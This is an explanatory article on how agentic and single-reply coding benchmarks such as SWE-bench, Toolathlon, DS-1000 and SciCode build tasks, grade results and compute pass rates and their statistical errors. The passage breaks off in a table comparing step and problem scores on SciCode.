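# Agentic coding benchmarks: what SWE-bench, Toolathlon, DS-1000 and SciCode measure, and how far their averages can be trusted

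## How a coding benchmark turns tasks into one score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming or software tasks, each with an automatic check of the result. Someone runs an AI system on every task and publishes the percentage it passes, called the pass rate. Companies put these percentages in their announcements of new models, and researchers use them to compare methods. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, found nine coding benchmarks in the launch reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Seven of the eight they could analyse report a pass rate. They advise readers to treat such a score as evidence about the abilities those tasks exercise, not as a measure of software engineering in general. Readers also need to know how the average is calculated to judge how much it can support,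 even for its own kind of task.

### From instructions to verdict

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a small invented task about an application that lets people log in with an empty password. The task consists of an instruction to fix this, the application's files, and two unit tests (short programs that run code and check the result). One test tries an empty password and the other tries no password value, and the application has to refuse both.

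An attempt could go like this:

1. The model gets the instruction and a list of tools: one to read a file, one to edit a file, one to run the tests.
2. A language model only produces text, so it can't open anything itself. It writes a request to read the files in the login folder. A separate program, the harness, does the reading and puts the contents into the model's next input.
3. The model writes a change to the code, and the harness saves it.
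4. The model asks for a test run. The harness runs the tests and sends back the error messages. Perhaps the application now refuses the empty password but crashes on the missing one, so the model edits again.
5. The model declares the job finished, or hits a limit on turns or time.
6. The grader runs the two required tests on the files as they now stand. If both pass, the attempt scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0.

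What the model claims in step 5 does not affect step 6. Anthropic applies the same rule to a flight-booking agent, whose message that the flight is booked counts only if the reservation exists in the database. The full version of the login task has extra graders: a second language model that rates code quality, automatic checks for style and security flaws, and a check on which tools the agent used. Anthropic notes that real coding evaluations typically use only unit tests and a quality rating.

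*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) follows the same plan with real software. Each task comes from an "issue" (a bug report or feature request on the code-sharing site GitHub) and the change that the project's developers later accepted as the fix. The system gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The grader applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of these tests fails on the old code and passes with the human fix, so it checks whether the problem is gone. A median of 51 further tests per task check that the rest of the software still works. Every test has to pass, so a patch that repairs most of the problem scores zero, as does one that repairs none of it.

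A result like "model X scores 60%" depends on the harness and the grader as well as the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) defines the harness, which many papers call a scaffold, as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model do agentic tasks. Harness designs differ a lot. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gives the model special commands for moving through a project, editing files and running tests. A simpler version, mini-SWE-agent, offers only Bash, the ordinary text command line. Agentless, as described in *SWE-MILE* (2026), takes the model through a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair, instead of using an open-ended loop.

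These choices affect scores. Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models through SWE-agent and a general-purpose harness on a small subset of SWE-bench, and SWE-agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The SWE-bench website has two rankings: the full leaderboard compares whole systems of any design, while the "Bash Only" view runs every model in mini-SWE-agent so that readers can compare the models themselves. The computer running the test also matters. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* argues that changing the resource or time limits amounts to changing the test.

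### One reply or many turns

The login task is agentic because the system reads files, runs programs and revises its work. Older coding benchmarks involve none of this. The standard example is HumanEval. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 164 hand-written problems, each giving the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest in a single reply, without seeing test results or revising its code. Unit tests then grade the code.

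DS-1000 is one of these single-reply benchmarks. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts data-science questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into short pieces of code with a gap for the model to fill. The reference solutions average 3.6 lines. The grader runs the completed code on test inputs. For about a fifth of the problems, it also checks that certain functions or keywords are present or absent, for instance to rule out a slow loop where the problem requires something faster.

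SciCode started out the same way. In *SciCode*, Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) split research problems into steps and prompted the model for one Python function per step. The prompt included the code from earlier steps, and the model had no tools to run anything. Evaluators can also give the same problems to an agent. Kapoor and colleagues did so with a tool-calling harness, whereas most earlier SciCode results came from bare models. A SciCode score should therefore be labelled as coming from an agent or a bare model.

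SWE-bench went through the same change. In the first experiments, a keyword search selected some files, the evaluators pasted them into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch in a single reply. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024, Yang and colleagues reached 12.5% with SWE-agent, far above the previous results of single-reply systems. "Agentic" therefore describes how people run a benchmark at least as much as the tasks in it.

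Toolathlon is agentic throughout, but programming is a minor part of it. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) gives the agent up to 100 turns and tools from a collection that spans 32 applications, including calendars, spreadsheets, online shops and databases. In one task, the agent goes through homework that students have emailed, runs each student's Python file to check for errors, and enters a mark of 10 or 0 in the course-management system Canvas. The agent has to find the right emails, use only each student's latest submission and put the mark next to the right name, but it doesn't have to write the homework. A script then compares the outcome with the correct one. A high Toolathlon score is decent evidence that an agent can handle software tools over a long task, but rather weak evidence that it can write programs.

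### Several attempts at the same task

Model output varies between runs, so one system can pass a task on its first attempt and fail it on the next. Benchmarks deal with this through three related measures. Suppose a system makes three attempts at each of three tasks:

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass |
| B | pass | fail | fail |
| C | fail | fail | fail |

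Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the system solves in one attempt. Averaged over the three attempts here, it is 4 passes out of 9, or 44%. Pass@3 is the share that the system solves at least once in three attempts. Tasks A and B qualify, so pass@3 is 67%. Pass^3 (read "pass hat three") is the share that it solves in all three attempts. Only task A qualifies, so pass^3 is 33%.

When k is smaller than the number of attempts, the calculation takes a little more care. Say the system makes r attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k, and Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, estimate pass^k, by considering every possible way to pick k of the r attempts:

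pass@k = 1 − C(r − c, k) / C(r, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(r, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. For task B with k = 2, there are three possible pairs of attempts. Two of them include the success, so the task's pass@2 is 2/3. No pair contains two successes, so its pass^2 is 0. Averaged over the three tasks, pass@2 is 56% and pass^2 is 33%. At k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/r, which is pass@1.

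The measures suit different uses. Codex, the early OpenAI code model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the hundred programs is right. The benchmark does this with tests, which a person who wants a function written usually doesn't have. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where every customer expects the agent to get it right. GPT-4o handled about 61% of their simulated shop requests in a single attempt, but it succeeded in all eight of eight attempts on only about 25%.

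Li and colleagues report all three measures for Toolathlon. Their best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had a pass@1 of 38.6%, a pass@3 of 51.9% and a pass^3 of 20.4%. With 108 tasks and three runs of each, these percentages imply that the model solved 22 tasks in all three runs, 25 in two, 9 in one and 52 in none. If it had had the same 38.6% chance of success on every task, pass@3 would have been about 77% and pass^3 about 6%. The model's chance of success therefore varies widely between tasks, and 38.6% is only the average. On most tasks it either succeeded in every run or failed in every run, and on the other 34 its results were mixed.

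### The average and its error

The usual headline figure is pass@1, which the SWE-bench site labels "% Resolved". For a single run it is a plain mean of zeros and ones. If task i scores sᵢ, either 0 or 1, then the score on n tasks is

p = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

and each task weighs 1/n. One task is worth 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified (a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers checked), 0.9 points on Toolathlon and 1.5 points on the 65 problems of SciCode's test set. Difficulty doesn't enter into it. The gold patches in SWE-bench, meaning the human fixes that serve as reference solutions, change 33 lines on average and 5,888 lines in the largest case, and each counts as one task.

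A benchmark's score depends heavily on what counts as a task. SciCode's 65 test problems contain 288 steps, and a problem counts as solved only if every step passes. In the standard set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model that Tian and colleagues tested, solved 26.0% of the steps but only 3 of the 65 problems (4.6%).

How precise is such a mean? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks that its makers might have written. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical distance between the score from one draw and the score on the whole pool. A result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root gives

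standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The error is largest at p = 0.5. There it works out as follows:

- 500 tasks (SWE-bench Verified): √(0.25/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points
- 108 tasks (Toolathlon): √(0.25/108) = 0.048, or 4.8 points
- 65 tasks (SciCode's test problems): √(0.25/65) = 0.062, or 6.2 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. A score of 50% on 500 tasks is therefore consistent with a success rate of about 46% to 54% across the whole task pool, while the same score on 65 problems is consistent with about 38% to 62%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. These intervals apply to a single score. The gap between two systems tested on the same tasks needs a different calculation, because both scores depend on the same sample of tasks.

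The formula often understates the standard error because it assumes that tasks are independent. The 1,000 problems in DS-1000 come from 451 forum questions, and all 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 projects. If a model tends to pass or fail related tasks together, the benchmark provides less information than its size suggests. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

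Repeated runs reduce the error only in part, because three attempts at the same 108 tasks provide less information than one attempt at 324 different tasks. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on Toolathlon, the formula gives an error of 4.7 points for a single run, and the counts above give about 4.0 points for the average of three. Li and colleagues print ±2.7 beside the score, but that is the spread between the three runs on the same tasks, so it leaves out the error that comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark.

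The formula also assumes that the grader is always correct. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, found that one of SciCode's 65 test problems has no unique answer, so no correct solution can pass it. They dropped it and released a corrected set of 64. The standard error would not have revealed the fault, because every system fails such a problem in every run.

| Benchmark | Year | Tasks | Kind of work | Grader |
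|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 2022 | 1,000 | Filling a gap in a short piece of data-science code, in one reply | Test cases, plus checks on the functions or keywords used in about a fifth of problems |
| SWE-bench | 2023 | 2,294 (Verified: 500) | Resolving issues in real Python projects; first run in one reply, now commonly with an agent | The project's own tests, run on the patched code |
| SciCode | 2024 | 80 problems, 65 of them in the test set | Writing scientific code step by step; designed for one reply per step, also run with an agent | Numerical and domain-specific tests; a problem counts only if every step passes |
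| Toolathlon | 2025 | 108 | Long chores across several applications, always with an agent | A script for each task that checks the final state |

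## SWE-bench and its successors: changes to real code repositories

SWE-bench takes its tasks from bug fixes and feature additions that programmers had already finished, which provided thousands of realistic tasks without anyone having to write them. The average score therefore depends on which projects the tasks came from, and more than a third came from one project, the web framework Django.

### Turning an old fix into a task

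On GitHub, a programmer who wants to change a project's code submits a pull request, a set of edits that the project's maintainers can review and merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from the repositories (the stored code and its history) of 12 popular Python projects. They then filtered them:

1. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, if it resolved at least one issue, and if it changed a test file. This left 11,407 candidates.
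2. They split each candidate in two. Edits to files with a word like "test" in their path became the task's tests, and the remaining edits became the gold patch.
3. They set up a computing environment for each release version of each project, with the Python version and libraries it needs.
4. They ran the tests on the old code, applied the gold patch, and ran the tests again. A candidate stayed in only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second time. They threw out candidates that wouldn't install, and those whose tests appeared to call a function that the human fix had created, because a solver can't guess what the human named it.

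That left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests they started with.

Researchers call the tests that changed result fail-to-pass tests, and those that passed both times pass-to-pass or regression tests. About 60% of the tasks have just one fail-to-pass test, so the repair itself is often judged by a single check. Step 1 excludes changes without an issue or without tests, which probably removes a lot of documentation, tidying-up and configuration work.

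One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation pages from the notes in a project's code. A user had reported that Sphinx formats a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. In an early single-reply experiment, the evaluators gave SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such tasks, this report and the full contents of the files the human fix had edited. SWE-Llama changed the right function, but its patch made the function behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. One of the project's tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the correct text, so the patch failed and the task scored zero.

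### Django's share of the average

*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists how many tasks come from each project in the full benchmark and in Verified, the 500-task subset used for most published scores.

| Project | Full set | Share | Verified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 850 | 37.1% | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy | 386 | 16.8% | 75 | 15.0% |
| scikit-learn | 229 | 10.0% | 32 | 6.4% |
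| Sphinx | 187 | 8.2% | 44 | 8.8% |
| Matplotlib | 184 | 8.0% | 34 | 6.8% |
| pytest | 119 | 5.2% | 19 | 3.8% |
| xarray | 110 | 4.8% | 22 | 4.4% |
| Astropy | 95 | 4.1% | 22 | 4.4% |
| Pylint | 57 | 2.5% | 10 | 2.0% |
| Requests | 44 | 1.9% | 8 | 1.6% |
| seaborn | 22 | 1.0% | 2 | 0.4% |
| Flask | 11 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.2% |

The overall score is an average of the success rates on each project, weighted by the project's share of the tasks. If a system improves by ten points on Django tasks alone, its Verified score rises by 4.6 points. Going from solving none of the seaborn and Flask tasks to solving all of them adds only 0.6. Readers therefore can't tell from the average alone whether a system is good at Python in general or just knows Django well.

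A common way to express such concentration is to divide 1 by the sum of the projects' squared shares. Twelve projects of equal size would give 12. The full benchmark gives about 5 and Verified a little under 4, so by this measure Verified is about as varied as a benchmark of four equal-sized projects.

This also adds to the uncertainty of the score for anyone who wants to generalise to other software. Suppose a system's true success rate differs from project to project, with a standard deviation of σ. If the projects are a random draw from a larger pool, the choice of projects contributes an error of

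σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₂²)

where w₁ to w₁₂ are the shares. With σ at 10 points, the error is 5.1 points on Verified, against 2.9 points if the 12 projects had equal shares. The 2.2 points that the simple formula gives for 500 independent tasks at a 50% score leave this out. And these 12 projects aren't a random draw: they are popular, well-tested and written in Python, so the formula is probably optimistic about how far the score carries over to private code in other languages.

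### Lite and Verified

The first variant, Lite, appeared in March 2024. The full benchmark was expensive to run, and early systems solved so few of its tasks that developers could hardly tell whether a change had helped. Jimenez and colleagues chose Lite's 300 tasks, from 11 of the 12 projects, to be more self-contained and to focus on bug fixes. These tasks are easier, and Claude 2 solved 3.0% of them compared with 2.0% of the full set.

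Verified had a different purpose, which was to remove tasks that were close to impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one in which a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn asks why a function ignores its "copy" option. The maintainers decided to retire the option, and the test passes only if the code gives a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion the solver never sees. A task from the algebra package SymPy is properly specified. The user gives a short expression that crashes a function, and the test checks that the function handles that expression correctly.

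To separate the two kinds, OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and, on a second scale, how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if any of its three developers gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. This rule, along with other major problems the developers reported, removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI took 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many of the harder ones as it could.

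GPT-4o's score doubled as a result, from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase could come from easier tasks. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 91% of the Verified tasks, compared with 77.8% of those in the original. OpenAI answered that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks. This is a decent argument, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because a clearly written issue makes a repair of any length easier.

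Reviewers answered questions about vague instructions and about tests that reject good work, but they could report a test that would accept bad work only in a free-text box. The review therefore did more to prevent unfair failures than undeserved passes, though it did not remove every task that causes unfair failures.

### More languages, and pictures

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages, including Java, Go, Rust and C. The post that introduces it gives one reason for the new set: the original SWE-bench tasks are all in Python, so developers could tune their harnesses to Python without lowering their scores. Multilingual uses the same collection method and the same two kinds of tests as the original. In the first run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of the Multilingual tasks, compared with 63% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

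Its success rates ranged from 29% in C and C++ to 58% in Rust. Each language group has only 42 to 44 tasks, which puts a standard error of about 7 or 8 points on each rate, so the order in the middle of the list means little. The post also concedes that some languages may just have ended up with harder tasks. Another of its caveats applies to the whole family: looking for well-defined issues with unambiguous tests tends to turn up small changes. The median gold patch in Multilingual modifies 10 lines. (Multi-SWE-bench, which Zan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-SWE-bench*, introduced, is a separate benchmark with a confusingly similar name and purpose.)

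Only 2% of the issues in the original SWE-bench contain an image, although people often report faults in web pages and charts with a screenshot. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) addresses this with 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript repositories for uses such as web interfaces, maps and data visualisation. The best system at the time solved 12.2%. The SWE-bench site now lists 480 tasks for this version, so newer scores may not be based on the same tasks as the 12.2% figure.

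### Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data, designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to fix several weaknesses of Verified. Many of Verified's repairs are trivial; by their count, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Its code is also public and popular, so the solutions were likely in models' training data.

Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three parts:

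| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Private, kept for checking later whether developers have tuned their systems to the public part |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code bought from start-ups; Scale AI publishes only the scores |

The public and held-out parts use code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code. But the code is still on the open web, so the licences are at most a legal deterrent, and the commercial part is much better protected.

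SWE-Bench Pro excludes changes of ten lines or fewer, and its average gold patch covers 107 lines in 4.1 files. It also caps each repository at 100 tasks, so no project can make up more than about 14% of the public set, compared with Django's 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The cap matters because results differ a lot between repositories. On some, every model tested solved less than 10% of the tasks, while on others certain models solved more than half.

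Larger changes are harder to grade. Adding a feature involves inventing names and making dozens of small decisions, so one person's version will fail tests written for another's. SWE-bench Pro deals with this by giving the solver more detail. One task asks for Google Books to be added as a back-up source of book data for the online catalogue Open Library. Along with the request, the solver gets a list of requirements that includes the name of a function to write, the format of a web address, and what to do when Google finds more than one match (log a warning and skip the book). If the tests depend on new functions or classes, a separate section lists their names and inputs.

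In one comparison, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with this extra material and 8.4% without it. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. A detailed specification could also make the programming itself easier, and their experiment can't separate the two effects. They acknowledge that Pro in its standard form tests whether a system can carry out a detailed specification, not whether it can resolve ambiguity.

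### The course of the scores

The figures below come from the benchmarks' own papers and posts, the report Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and two later OpenAI posts, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| Date | Version | Score | System | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
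| October 2023 | Full | 1.96% | Claude 2, single reply | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | Full | 20% | Top of the leaderboard | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Lite | 43% | Top of the leaderboard | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Verified | 33.2% | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| About August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% | Best published score | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% | Best published score | OpenAI |
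| June 2026 | Verified | 95.0% | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 2025 | Pro, public | 23.3% | GPT-5, medium effort, $2 limit per task | Deng and colleagues |
| 2025 | Pro, public | 43.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Deng and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Pro, public | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |

A SWE-bench score means little unless the version is named. In August 2024, the best systems scored 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on Lite, although the tasks in both came from the same pool.

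Scores on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI described this as a slowdown and asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It stopped reporting Verified scores, citing broken tasks and memorised solutions. Scores then began to rise faster again. About four months later, Fable 5 averaged 95.0% over five runs, a further gain of about 70 tasks.

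At that level the benchmark is close to saturation. Fable 5 leaves about 25 tasks unsolved, and its half-point difference from Mythos 5 amounts to two or three tasks, well within the standard error of about one point. The two scores also don't compare separately trained models under the same conditions, because Fable 5 ran with its production safeguards, which hand certain requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this is why Fable 5 scores slightly lower on some benchmarks. Verified can still distinguish systems that are further apart, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the same report lists at 80.6%.

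Scores from different publishers may also cover different tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses only 484 of the 500 tasks in its own SWE-bench evaluations, because it has validated only those on its computers. A system that solves 80% of the 484 could score anywhere from 77.4% to 80.6% on all 500. That range is about half as wide as the six-point rise before February 2026.

OpenAI reports an even steeper rise on Pro, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the starting score is too low. It comes from GPT-5 at medium effort, in runs that Deng and colleagues stopped once a task had cost $2. At high effort, GPT-5 solved 25.9% under this limit and 41.8% in their main results, where they mention no cost limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led those results with 43.6%. Measured from 43.6%, the gain by June 2026 is 37 points instead of 57, which is still very fast for a benchmark designed to be hard.

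The harness also accounts for some differences in scores. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran GPT-5.4 in the same plain harness as every other model and got 50.5%, whereas OpenAI had reported 57.7%. OpenAI has since stopped recommending the benchmark, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The commercial part of Pro is the most interesting check on this, because models can't have seen its code on the open web. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score there, 17.8%. GPT-5 at high effort got 15.7%, far below its results on the public part. According to Wombatech, a website that tracks Pro scores, Claude Opus 4.6 led Scale AI's commercial ranking in June 2026 with 47.1%, and GPT-5.4 led the public one with 59.1%. If those figures are right, models have improved a great deal on private code too, and exposure to public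 solutions can't explain the whole rise. The figures don't show how large the gap between the two parts still is for any one model, since the leaders are different models and the parts may differ in difficulty.

### What a pass shows

Getting a patch through both kinds of tests is hard, because the projects in the original benchmark average 438,000 lines of code and the issue often gives little sign of where the fault is. An agent that passes most of these tasks without knowing the answers in advance can navigate a large program and make a working change.

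The tests check only some of the program's behaviour. In the SymPy example, the new test checks one expression against one correct result. A patch that handled this expression but crashed on similar ones could still pass, as long as it didn't break the older tests.

They also don't check how the code is written. When Jimenez and colleagues read a sample of early model patches, they found simple code that solved the exact problem and made little use of what the project already contained. Human fixes often improved the surrounding structure and prevented related problems. Claude 2's patches averaged 19.6 lines, compared with 44.1 for the human patches for the same tasks. Newer models may write very differently, but pass rates don't measure that.

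These benchmarks don't test maintenance, because the evaluation software resets the repository before each task to the state just before the human fix. A model never has to build on its own earlier patches, so it isn't penalized for a clumsy repair that would slow down later changes. No reviewer asks for a second version, and the benchmarks don't measure whether the maintainers would merge the patch. Most of the larger design decisions are also already made in the issue or, in Pro, in the list of requirements.

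Senior SWE-Bench, a newer benchmark, gives some idea of how much this could matter. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports two figures for each model. The "basic" solve rate ignores taste, while the "tasteful" solve rate also accounts for task-specific design preferences and a judge's view of the code.

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of basic solves that remain |
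|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first of the four by one measure and last by the other. The exact percentages depend on the judge's idea of good code, and another team of engineers might disagree with it. But a reversal this large is a good reason not to treat a ranking by pass rate as a ranking by code quality.

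## DS-1000 and SciCode: data-science and scientific code

DS-1000 and SciCode test whether a model can write short pieces of Python, without having to navigate a large program. Passing depends more on knowing the right library function or formula. Grading is harder because this code mostly returns numbers, tables and charts, and two correct programs can return slightly different numbers. DS-1000 handles this fairly well. In SciCode, most of the strongest models' failures turned out to be caused by errors in the benchmark.

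### DS-1000: filling gaps in data-science code

Lai and colleagues built DS-1000 from popular Stack Overflow questions, each with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer. They sampled 4,500 of these, rated them on criteria such as usefulness and clarity, and kept 451. Five of the researchers rewrote these as 1,000 problems with tests. The work, from choosing the questions to checking the finished problems, took them about 1,200 hours.

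| Library | Main use | Problems | Codex-002's score, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | Tables | 291 | 30.1% |
| NumPy | Arrays of numbers | 220 | 46.5% |
| Matplotlib | Charts | 155 | 57.0% |
| Scikit-learn | Machine learning | 115 | 53.7% |
| SciPy | Scientific computing | 106 | 34.8% |
| PyTorch | Neural networks | 68 | 47.7% |
| TensorFlow | Neural networks | 45 | 53.4% |
| All | | 1,000 | 43.3% |

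Codex-002, a version of OpenAI's early code model, did best of the five models in the first experiments, and the weakest model scored 7.4%. Pandas has the most problems, and Codex-002 scored lowest on them, which pulls its average down. Ten extra points on Pandas would raise the overall score by 2.9 points, while ten on TensorFlow would raise it by less than half a point. Prompt layout also mattered. Codex-002 scored 39.2% when all the surrounding code came before the gap instead of on both sides of it.

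Here is a simplified problem of the kind in DS-1000. A table called `df` has a column A with the values 1, 2 and 3, and a column B with the values 4, 5 and 6. The user wants two more columns, `inv_A` and `inv_B`, that hold 1 divided by each value, and doesn't want a slow loop. The prompt contains this request, the code that creates the table, and a gap. One line fills it:

`result = df.join((1 / df).add_prefix("inv_"))`

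The grader runs the code on a test table and compares `result` with the correct table. It then searches the model's code for loops. Code that used a loop to compute the same columns would pass the comparison but fail this second check. Such extra checks are most common in NumPy, where 36% of problems have one, and no Matplotlib problem has any.

Answers to popular questions are widely available online, so a model may have memorized them. Lai and colleagues tested this on 20 exercises from numpy-100, a set whose solutions people have copied thousands of times on GitHub. Codex-002 got 72.5% right. Its score fell to 50.8% when the researchers rephrased the exercises without changing the answers. It fell to 23.6% when they changed the answers without making the exercises harder for a person, for instance by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. On 36% of these changed exercises, the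 model still gave the original answer.

They therefore rewrote many of the DS-1000 problems in the same way. The example above could be rewritten to ask for exponentials instead of inverses. The benchmark contains 152 rephrased problems, 235 with a changed answer, 162 deliberately made harder, and 451 that keep the original question. On comparable problems, Codex-002's score fell 3.4 points when the problems were rephrased and 9.0 when the answers were changed, much less than on numpy-100. The rewriting is a decent defence against memorisation, but models could still answer the 45% of problems that keep the original question from memory.

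Lai and colleagues checked how often the grader was wrong by having Codex-002 answer 10 problems per library 40 times each, then reading all 2,800 answers. Of the answers the grader accepted, 1.8% were incorrect, and of those it rejected, 0.5% were correct. The grader wrongly accepted at least one answer on 5.7% of the problems and wrongly rejected at least one on the same percentage.

These figures are good, but they describe the mistakes of one model from 2022. The problems have only 1.6 test cases on average, so a program can pass without solving the general problem. In the example, code that works only for columns called A and B would pass if the test table used the same names. The original grader runs fixed library versions, the newest that worked with Python 3.7.10, so a model that has learned newer functions can write sensible code that crashes.

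*DSCodeBench* (2025), which proposes a replacement for DS-1000, criticises it for vague problem statements, inconsistent formats and too little variety in its test inputs. The criticism of the test inputs is hard to rebut, but the one about vagueness is partly a matter of taste, since Lai and colleagues wanted problems that read like real users' questions, which are often vague.

DS-1000 now seems to be used mainly in research. GPT-3.5-turbo failed 562 of its 1,000 problems in *Knowledge-Enhanced Program Repair for Data Science Code* (2025), a study that tried to repair the faulty programs. Its score was therefore 43.8%, about the same as Codex-002's. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new models, does not list DS-1000 among the current or retired tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

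### SciCode: research problems in dependent steps

Tian and colleagues built SciCode from scripts that scientists use in their own research. Many of these scripts helped produce published papers, but scientists rarely release them, so models are less likely to have seen them. The 80 problems span 16 subfields, with 37 problems in physics, 14 in mathematics, 13 in materials science, and 8 each in chemistry and biology. The median problem has 3 steps, and the longest has 15.

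Publishers disagree about the number of steps because some quote the total for the whole benchmark beside the number of test problems. Princeton University's SciCode leaderboard, for instance, gives 338 steps for 65 problems. The correct counts are these:

| Portion | Problems | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 15 | 50 |
| Test | 65 | 288 |
| Whole benchmark | 80 | 338 |
| Corrected test set, SciCode-Verified | 64 | 287 |

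The development problems come with public solutions, which people can use as examples in a prompt. Scores come from the test problems.

Later steps use the results of earlier ones. One problem involves a row of tiny particles held in place by laser light. The calculation starts with the force that the light creates between the particles. This force affects how fast each particle vibrates and how strongly a vibration passes to its neighbours, and those quantities go into a matrix that describes the whole row. If the force is wrong, the matrix is wrong too, even if the code that builds it is correct.

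Evaluators can prevent this by giving the model the reference code for the earlier steps. They can also supply background text in which a scientist explains the theory and the formulas. In the standard set-up, the model gets no background text and builds on its own earlier code. Adding only the background text raised the share of steps that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 26.0% to 35.4%, and the number of problems it solved from 3 to 8 out of 65. The background text also changes which ability SciCode tests, because the model mostly has to turn the formulas into code instead of having to know or derive them.

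The tests compare the numbers from the model's code with those from the reference code. Some also check that the code reproduces a known scientific result. For example, in a standard simulation of magnetism, the material should change state at about the temperature that theory predicts.

### Counting steps or whole problems

If a model has an 80% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of solving a five-step problem is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Over many such problems, it would score 80% if the publisher counted steps and 33% if it counted problems. The problem-level score would be 51% with three steps per problem and under 4% with 15.

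Artificial Analysis counts the steps a model solves, and Epoch AI republishes its figures. *About SciCode*, a results page from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, counts whole problems. Both include the background text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59% at Artificial Analysis, according to figures that Hu and colleagues recorded in July 2026, and 26.2% at Berkeley Lab in February. Because the two scores measure different things, the gap between them does not show that either is wrong.

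Real steps aren't independent, so the step score doesn't determine the problem score. Two results on the corrected test set show how much the pattern of failures matters. The counts follow from the percentages that Hu and colleagues report:

| Model | Steps failed (of 287) | Step score | Problems failed (of 64) | Problem score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 97.2% | 8 | 87.5% |
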